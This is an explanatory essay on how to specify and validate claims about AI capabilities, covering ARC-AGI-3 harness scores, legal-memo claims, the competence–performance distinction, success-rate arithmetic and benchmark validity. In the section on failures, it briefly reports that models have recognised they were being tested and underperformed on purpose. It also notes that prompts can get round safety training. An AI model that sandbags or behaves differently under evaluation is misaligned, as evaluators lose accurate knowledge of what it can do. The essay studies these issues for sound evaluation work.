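# Evidence for what an AI system can do, for which users and over what time

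## What a claim about an AI system's capability must specify

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task under stated conditions. Companies make such claims when they announce products, and the claims influence investment, regulation and decisions about where to use the systems. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a recurring fault in these claims. A company tests a system on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then credits it with something broad, such as reasoning. They recommend asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Nobody can tell whether they match if the claim is vague.

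A model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and returns an output. To carry out a task with many steps, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, feeds back the result of each step and determines how much of its earlier work it sees again. Many testers call this a harness. A configuration is everything a tester runs, meaning the model version, the instructions, the tools, the scaffold, the computing budget and any human who takes part. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems. An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a configuration does, from running a benchmark to watching professionals work with a product for a month.

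### One benchmark, several scores

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the difference between a model and a configuration can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It is a set of small games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player is not told how to play or what the goal is, and has to work out both by pressing a few keys or selecting cells. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number that human players needed. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%, although humans could solve every game.

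OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize published two scores for it the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every developer, that lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, a step called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

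| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures differ in effort as well as harness, since 62.7% is the result at maximum effort and 99.9% is the result at high effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both are run at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Effort affects the score a great deal with the Standard harness and very little with the adapter. Oddly, with the Standard harness the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Under ARC Prize's testing policy each score comes from a single run, so these figures alone cannot show how much of such a difference is due to chance. The policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve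 runs in the table cost more than that, between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so a reader has to take the computing budget from the reported results.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued in July about which set-up is fair. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reran the test with retained reasoning and compaction, and argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* notes that commercial developers fit their harnesses to each model's quirks. ARC Prize argued that a plain, common harness makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. Both arguments hold, but for different purposes. A researcher who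 compares models across developers needs the common harness, while a customer whose product retains the reasoning learns more from results with the adapter. ARC Prize now reports both results, and its policy is to label each.

Comparing scores earned with different harnesses can mislead. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, has 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent thirteenfold rise in eight weeks. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's official harness, while GPT-6 Astra earned the higher one with OpenAI's adapter. With the official harness for both models, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role. In November the list gained a row for GPT-6.2 with a score of 100.00%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz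 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the result for the Astra version. The row covers two versions, Astra and Sol, and names no harness, so a reader who has only the list cannot tell which configuration earned the score.

### The five fields

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a minimum record for any result about an AI system's capability, with five fields: object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. Reynolds designed the record to check whether findings from separate studies can be combined into one argument, but a single claim needs the same five entries.

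The object is the thing under evaluation, normally a configuration. The population of cases is the rule that determines which cases count, not a list of the cases someone tried. "Legal tasks" doesn't provide such a rule, because nobody can use it to decide whether a particular request counts. Conditions are the circumstances of the test, such as the prompt, access to tools and the scoring method. The outcome is what the tester records, which might be a correct answer, a defect in a document or a loss to a client. The period includes both the system version and the span of time to which the claim applies.

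For the score of 99.9%, the object was GPT-6 Astra at high effort with the Provider Adapter. The population was a set of unpublished games that ARC Prize's designers built to avoid words, numbers, cultural symbols and close resemblance to existing video games, and to take a person about 20 minutes to finish. The conditions were a single run with no instructions, web search or means of running code. The outcome was efficiency, measured only in actions. Reasoning steps and retries inside the model do not count, so a system can deliberate for any length of time before each move. The human baseline for each level is the median among only the players who completed it. The period was that of the model version ARC Prize ran in September 2026.

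A harness can count as part of the object or as a condition, depending on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through one interface, so the model is the object and the harness is a condition. It uses the adapter to test how well a model does with its provider's features, so those features become part of the object. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns that the human testers had no code interpreter. Reynolds similarly lists the prompt as a condition for a benchmark but as part of the object for a finished product. Either classification works if both sides of a comparison use the same one.

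The user is specified as part of the object or the population, not in a separate field. A person who works with the system is part of the object. If a lawyer corrects a draft, the quality of the final memo depends on both the lawyer and the software. When the claim is about whom the system serves, users belong to the population because they determine what the cases are like. A claim that a chatbot correctly answers workers' questions about dismissal has to cover the questions as workers word them, including questions in which they forget to mention relevant facts. Sometimes one person belongs to both the object and the population, as when a lawyer writes the request and later reviews the memo.

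ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games that have no user, so it does not measure how well a model understands what a user wants. This helps to explain how GPT-6.2 Astra could score 100% and still irritate its customers. TecStudio relays complaints that the model interrupted long tasks to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), credits it with solving extremely hard problems but finds it poor at working out what the user wanted. These are unmeasured impressions, but they do not conflict with the score.

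### Four meanings of a time span

Claims about AI systems often include a length of time, but the same words can refer to different quantities. An "eight-hour task" may be one that takes a skilled person eight hours or one that takes the system eight hours.

The time people take to do a task is a property of the task and doesn't indicate how long a machine takes. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average human time at about 30 seconds for the puzzles of the first ARC-AGI benchmark and about 300 seconds for those of the second. For the games of the third, the designers allowed a session of roughly 20 minutes. In the human tests, people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or ten minutes a game.

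How long the system runs unattended is a property of the configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in which Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The shorter time is the better result here, whereas completing tasks that take people longer is usually the better result, since those tasks tend to be harder. A long unattended run may mean that the system can keep going without help, or merely that it is slow.

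Third, a claim must specify how long the person has been using the system. A lawyer in the first week with a research tool is still learning what to ask it. After six months, the same lawyer may catch more of its errors, or may trust it more and catch fewer, and a study that lasts one afternoon cannot show which of these happens.

Finally, a claim must specify the period for which the result holds. The leading systems scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but that figure was badly out of date by September, even though the games still took people as long as before.

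### Filling in the blanks

"This system can do legal research" is the kind of sentence that appears in product announcements. Reynolds works through a hypothetical case in which a group of employment lawyers in Ontario considers a research tool, and his details are enough to rewrite the sentence as a full claim:

> This build of the model drafts a one-page memo using a fixed index of the firm's legal database, fixed retrieval settings, a fixed prompt and memo template, and a citation checker. A lawyer then reviews the memo line by line under the firm's written instructions. From January to June 2027, this process produces a memo free of substantive defects for at least 98 of every 100 eligible requests. A request is eligible if it is in English, concerns Ontario law, gives the relevant dates and employment facts, and asks either whether a termination clause is enforceable or what period of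 notice is reasonable. The claim lapses early if the firm changes any part of this process.

The 98 and the dates are invented for this example, and the firm would have to establish the actual rate by sampling its own requests. Filling in the fields makes the claim specific enough for someone to show that it is false, but doesn't make it true. Although the claim is narrow, it is all the firm needs to decide whether to use the tool for two kinds of request. A vendor who wants to cover all of Canadian employment law can widen the population and produce evidence from the other provinces.

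Reynolds distinguishes four things that "this system" could have meant: the base model, the model connected to a database, the complete application with its citation checker, or the memo after a lawyer's review. A developer's high score on a legal benchmark is a result for the base model. The firm's claim is about the reviewed memo, and any success there is partly due to the lawyer.

The phrase "legal research" did not specify the population of requests. The benchmark in Reynolds's example supplies a fixed set of materials with each question. A good score is therefore no evidence that the model can find current law, or tell a controlling authority, which a court has to follow, from a case that is merely similar. The firm's rule also excludes requests about other jurisdictions, requests with missing facts and novel constitutional questions. If dismissed employees began typing in their own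 questions, the population would change even with the same software.

The claim that the system "can do" the task did not specify the conditions, including the instructions given to the reviewer. A lawyer who checks that every cited case exists will catch invented cases, but has to run an independent search to find relevant cases that were left out.

They also left the outcome unspecified, an omission that has already misled buyers. Vendors of legal research tools advertised citations free of hallucinations, which are false content invented by a model. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and that the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers on more than 60%. Even a true claim about citations would not have covered the incomplete answers, because a memo can cite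 only real cases and still omit the one that decides the matter. The firm's version therefore counts any substantive defect in the finished memo.

The present-tense "can" left the period unspecified. The rates that Magesh and colleagues measured apply to the products as they were at the time, and Reynolds does not use them as an estimate for a new application. He uses them only to identify a type of error that the firm should count. The firm's own result will have the same limit. A new model build or database index would make it a different product, even under the same name, and the firm would then have to sample its memos again.

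## Having a capability and showing it

The Ontario law firm claims that its process produces a sound memo for at least 98 of every 100 eligible requests. People who say that a model "can" draft legal memos often mean instead that the model has the ability, whether or not a particular test brings it out. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is what the speaker manages to say or understand on a given occasion.

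We can't tell from a single failure whether someone lacks the knowledge or something else got in the way. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". Listeners also lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

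To find out whether a subject lacks an ability or only fails to show it, psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Compared with the failure to speak, this is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

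Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines. Hu and Frank (2024) applied it to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They tested analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar, and varied how much each test demanded beyond the ability it was meant to measure. Heavier demands lowered the scores, most of all for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Those models are now old, but the large gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that test conditions still matter a great deal.

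Evaluators also risk applying a double standard to people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. An evaluator does this by excusing a person's slip as a lapse of attention but taking a model's slip as proof of missing knowledge. Evaluators can avoid it by either excusing comparable errors in both or counting them in both under matched conditions.

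### The conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin turn the distinction into a definition. They start from a view they attribute to most people in machine learning, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. They count the prompt, the method of choosing each output word and the surrounding software as background conditions, not as parts of the model. On this view, saying that a model can do X means that at least one configuration built on it would succeed.

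This view credits models with too much, because a model can give a correct answer without working it out. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model will be correct every time without doing the addition. Similarly, someone who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries can sort that collection perfectly without being able to detect a forgery.

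Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. More precisely, a model can do X if, under some background conditions and across many queries, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. Philosophers have analysed human abilities in similar terms since the early twentieth century.

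An evaluator can test whether a model is trying by checking that its output changes if, and only if, the input changes in a way that matters to the task. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 in "what is 23 + 34" should change its answer, but rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model told to output 57 fails this test because it also outputs 57 for the new numbers. A model that passes the test but gets the sum wrong has tried and failed.

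A full evaluation tests the model on many queries under several sets of background conditions. The evaluator discards the outputs in which the model was not trying and calculates the success rate among the rest. If the rate is high enough under any one set of conditions, the model has the ability.

### Four hard cases

Developers train chat models on human preferences so that they decline harmful requests. Such a model may never produce hate speech in an ordinary test, but Harding and Sharadin argue that it usually keeps the ability. They point out that suitable prompts get round the training and that a little further training undoes it. On their account, safety training changes how often the model tries, but hardly affects how often it succeeds when it does. Their evidence comes from models from 2023 and earlier, so it does not establish how easily anyone could undo the training of a current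 model. A test that scores every refusal as a failure mixes up these two rates. The answer also depends on whether the claim is about the model or the product built on it. If a company puts a perfect content filter around the model, the product cannot deliver hate speech, although the model can still produce it.

Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at coding between two versions. The newer version had only changed how it laid out its code, and the scoring method could not handle the new layout. The model would have passed under a more tolerant scoring method, so it has the ability according to the conditional analysis.

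Sometimes a tester can avoid the answer format by not asking the model for an answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so a tester can check whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes locating a model's competence in these probabilities and its performance in its answers to prompts. This method works only where the developer gives access to the probabilities. It is also easier to pass than a test that requires answers, since a model may carry information that it cannot use in an answer. If a customer's software accepts only correctly formatted files, a model that cannot produce that format cannot do the job.

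The word "reliably" excludes a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a correct proof, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a task. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the upper one, the model solves the task reliably. Between them, results vary widely from try to try.

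The upper threshold is a choice that depends on the stakes. A rate of one in a thousand may be too high for harmful outputs, but it is too low to be useful for correct memos. The configuration also matters, because a model that is unreliable in a single run can be part of a reliable system. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a developer can run the model 5,000 times and keep whatever passes. If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, this set-up finds a correct answer more than 99% of the time.

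When a model succeeds at a task only after further training, Harding and Sharadin count the retrained network as a new model, so its success is not directly a success of the old one. But if the extra training took very little computing power compared with the original training, they regard the success as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computing needed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training.

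The content of the training matters at least as much as the amount. A few examples of how to lay out an answer cannot have taught a model chemistry, but thousands of worked chemistry problems could have. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, so anyone who bases a claim on a retrained model should report what the training contained.

### What "trying" can mean for a model

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a minimal sense that doesn't depend on any view about machine minds. In this sense, a model is trying to add if addition predicts its outputs, across changed inputs, better than rival explanations such as repetition or guesswork do. This is their reply to the objection that trying requires a will or an intention, which a model may not have.

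They accept that their behavioural test has limits. It cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs, as understanding a text and tracking which words tend to occur together might. It is hard to apply to translation, where almost any change to the input ought to change the output. It is also unclear how much a question must be reworded before a model can no longer answer it from memory. In such cases evaluators may have to examine the network's internal workings. These limits matter a great deal to anyone who claims that a model understands the law, but not much to the law firm, which would be equally happy with either explanation of a sound memo.

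Because the evaluation procedure discards outputs, it also lets a sympathetic evaluator excuse failures. Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to decide in advance how to test whether a model tried, and to be wary when it tried on only a narrow range of queries. Even then, the success rate can mislead a customer. If a model attempts 20 requests out of 100 and gets 19 right, it succeeds on 95% of its attempts, but the customer gets only 19 usable answers. An evaluator should publish both numbers.

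The most difficult objection concerns a model that cannot try. Safety training could be so effective that no prompt leads the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so under the analysis it has the ability, but most people would say that the training had removed it. Harding and Sharadin answer by adding a condition from the literature on human abilities, that some action must be practically available to the model that would typically lead to X if the model tried it. For a model that outputs only text, they measure availability by the probability that it produces text that counts as the action. The perfectly trained model has no such action available, so it lacks the ability. This is a good answer, but it makes ability a matter of degree, and an evaluator can never try every prompt to confirm that the probability is negligible.

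### Why a failure proves less than a success

The definition requires success under *some* set of background conditions, so a model that succeeds under one set has the ability. Failure under one set is weaker evidence, because showing that a model lacks the ability requires ruling out every set.

A success shows that the configuration did the task at least once, unless it cheated or repeated a memorised answer. This is evidence of a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure has many possible causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the answer, and recommends diagnosing a weakness only from a consistent pattern across similar questions. The tester may also have done too little elicitation, which means using instructions, tools, training or repeated tries to get a system's best performance.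 Models have sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and sometimes underperformed on purpose.

An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 illustrates how much elicitation can matter. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Before that summer, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

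Sumner asked the model to try again. It ran for a day and a half with about 60 subagents, which are other instances of the model that work on parts of a problem. They ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going", which Anthropic thinks helped because the model's output had at first been sceptical about making progress. The run produced a proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, whereas someone who had stopped after 650 failed ideas would have reported no progress.

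The second attempt also failed to prove the full hypothesis, and Anthropic did not expect that attempt's techniques to lead to a proof. By late November, Claude and a mathematician had proved the full hypothesis. A failure is stronger evidence of inability when testers have varied the conditions and removed the likely obstacles, as the researchers did with Nim. A safety argument that relies on what a system cannot do needs evidence of this kind.

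The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin argue that giving every model the same prompt is unfair when comparing abilities, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. They propose that evaluators look for the conditions in which each model does best. That supports OpenAI's side of the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, at least on the question of what a model can do. But with this approach, an evaluator who spends a week tuning the prompt for one model and an hour tuning it for another will partly be measuring the difference in effort.

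### At least once or every time

"Can do" and "reliably does" lead to very different numbers even for one system on one task. Let *p* be the probability of success on a single try and *k* the number of tries, and assume that the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the probability that every try fails. The probability that every try succeeds is

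*p*^*k*

If a system has probability *p* = 0.5 of succeeding on each of *k* = 8 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 1/256, or 99.6%, and the probability of eight successes is 1/256, or 0.4%. A developer could advertise the first figure and a critic could publish the second for the same system.

| Success rate on one try | At least one success in 8 | Success in all 8 |
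|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | 0.000001% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92.3% |

The rate of at least one success in several attempts is the more useful figure when someone can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. For example, a programmer with good automatic tests can generate eight versions of a program and keep one that passes. The rate of success on every attempt matters when errors are harmful or hard to spot. Knowing that one of eight memos is probably sound does not help a lawyer who cannot tell which one it is.

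The formulas also show that a short run of failures proves little. A system with a 30% success rate will fail all eight attempts in about 6% of eight-attempt tests. A system with a success rate of one in a thousand will almost certainly fail all eight.

Both formulas apply to a single task with a fixed success rate, but an average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. Suppose a system always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its average is 50%, but with eight tries at each task it still solves only half of them, and it solves those all eight times. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) considers a chess program that could defeat a world champion and lose to an amateur. An average over all its games would not reveal this weakness. Burden recommends relating results to the demands of each task, for example by finding the largest maze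 a system can reliably solve instead of the percentage of mazes it solved in a particular test.

### One proof and 4,000 problems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked it separately, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relies only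 on Lean's three standard axioms.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for this single success. A prover that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake would get a 1,000-step proof right about four times in 100,000. A proof of this length therefore requires either extremely reliable steps or a very good way of finding and repairing errors, and Lean helps with the repairs.

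Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so another company's work was also a condition of the success. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do X from the claim that a user can do X with the model. The proof establishes the second kind of claim, that an expert in number theory working with Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

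Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects to the popular belief that AI solved the problem alone, and Alpöge's account supports this objection. Marcus also argues that current AI could not have done it alone, which is a claim about inability and needs different evidence. The attempt that Sumner supervised, without an expert, failed, but it is a single case from months earlier and used a model that Anthropic identifies only as an unreleased research version. Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in an eleven-day run that began in August. Humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The run shows that Claude could sustain a very long mathematical project with little help, but not that it could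 have found the route to a new proof of the same difficulty, since mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. A direct test of Marcus's claim would be to have the November model attempt the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge or access to his proof. Later models will be harder to test in this way because their training data may include the proof.

A single success also cannot show how often such efforts succeed, because that requires knowing how many were made. On 6 October, OpenAI provided such a total when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that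 most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this is not quite a success rate, because the 372 are families of related results that may not match the original problems one to one and that include partial progress as well as full solutions. OpenAI also warns that results without a formal proof may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Unlike the Riemann proof, the release does support the claim that this model made progress on hundreds of open problems with very little human direction, at a rate of very roughly one in eleven on OpenAI's list. The rate would have been different on a list of easier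 or harder problems.

The rate also does not predict what more tries would achieve. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of being solved in a single try, eight tries at each would solve about 54% of them. But open problems vary widely in difficulty, so the true figure could be far lower. The release shows only that this model did not solve the remaining problems with the effort OpenAI spent. Claude tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis without success, then helped to prove it a few months later.

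## From a test score to a capability

A formal proof that passes a computer's checks is direct evidence that whoever wrote it solved the problem. The evidence for most capability claims is less direct. Someone asks a model a set of questions, counts the right answers and infers a broader ability.

Suppose a model correctly answers 950 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) warns that people might take such a score for doctor-level expertise, although passing an exam is only a small part of what doctors do. People could use the score to support claims of very different breadth:

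- The model will answer about 95% of new questions of the same kind correctly.
- It will do about as well on medical questions in other formats, such as written answers about a case.
- It is good at medical reasoning.
- It will diagnose patients accurately.
- A hospital should use it to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of a test score, so it belongs to the interpretation rather than the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The 950 correct answers can be strong evidence about the system's performance on new exam questions but weak evidence about its performance with patients.

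Salaudeen and colleagues also distinguish claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on exam questions. A construct, such as medical reasoning, is a property that people can't observe directly and must infer from results.

### Three accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) followed an attempt by a committee of the American Psychological Association to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Personality can't be measured directly, so there is nothing to compare a personality test's scores with. Cronbach and Meehl instead defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations among constructs and observable results. For example, a theory of medical reasoning might predict that models with more of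 it are better at choosing the next blood test, somewhat better at reasoning in general, and no better at translating poetry. If exam scores follow these predictions across many models, the results support interpreting the scores as a measure of medical reasoning. Agreement with related measures is convergent evidence, and a lack of agreement with unrelated measures is discriminant evidence.

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treat validation as an argument from a score to an interpretation or a use. Whoever makes the argument states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, and gathers evidence for and against each one. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed span can make the whole bridge useless. Messick includes the consequences of using a test, so an argument for using exam scores in a hospital also has to cover what happens to the patients. Neither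 Messick nor Kane requires medical reasoning to exist as a distinct thing inside the model.

In a 2004 paper, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued that a valid test of an attribute is one where the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. Unlike the definition above, this account makes validity a property of the test. On this account, a model's high score on a medical exam is misleading if the model memorised the answers, because medical reasoning didn't produce the score.

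### The case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best basis for current research on language models. Freiesleben rules out the alternatives, starting with Borsboom's account, which would require researchers to show that a model has reasoning as an internal attribute, not just that it behaves like a person who reasons.

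A defender of Borsboom could reply that researchers who study the inside of networks will find the parts responsible for reasoning. Freiesleben answers that they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. The defender could instead accept that models have no attributes such as reasoning and stop measuring them, but people would then lose a useful way to describe and predict what models do. Finally, the defender could say that the capability is the behaviour. But doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another, so only a web of correlations would remain, which is close to what Cronbach and Meehl proposed.

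The next premise is that Messick and Kane avoid the question of existence but offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means. An argument from exam scores to medical reasoning needs an account of medical reasoning, and Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network to provide that account. Finally, Freiesleben argues that a network gives the word "reasoning" a meaning without assuming anything about what is inside the model. Researchers can also build richer networks for models than for people, because they can easily run another benchmark on the same models, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same volunteers on many constructs.

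Freiesleben proposes that researchers design the network before they write any test. They could start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities, which describes reasoning as a combination of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores into a weighted average, and check that this average rises with working memory but is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

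Borsboom has objected that relations alone can fix the meaning of few, if any, psychological terms, which Freiesleben blames on the simple networks that psychologists have had to work with. Borsboom has also argued that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that any real cause would produce correlations, so a test has to show them on either account, and that a test which does show them gives some justification for using the human word. This reply concedes a good deal, because if larger models do better on every medical test, scores on those tests will correlate whether they measure medical reasoning or something else that improves with size.

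Using a human theory is also open to question, because abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in models. Freiesleben chooses one partly because readers will interpret "reasoning" as they would for a person, and accepts that the network may need to change. But when a predicted correlation fails to appear, the data do not show whether the benchmark or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but a researcher who always did so could end up keeping a human theory that does not fit models at all.

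### Do benchmarks measure what their labels say?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores hardly differed and four because of formatting problems. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

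Often they did not. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which individual questions each model would get right, first using one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks, then using a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs that combined reasoning and knowledge, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved predictions no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another.

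The method can detect a difference when there is one. The gain was 0.062 for pairs that combined a benchmark that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests with one that penalises it for refusing harmless ones.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently, so a good result on one is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

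BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. Developers often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

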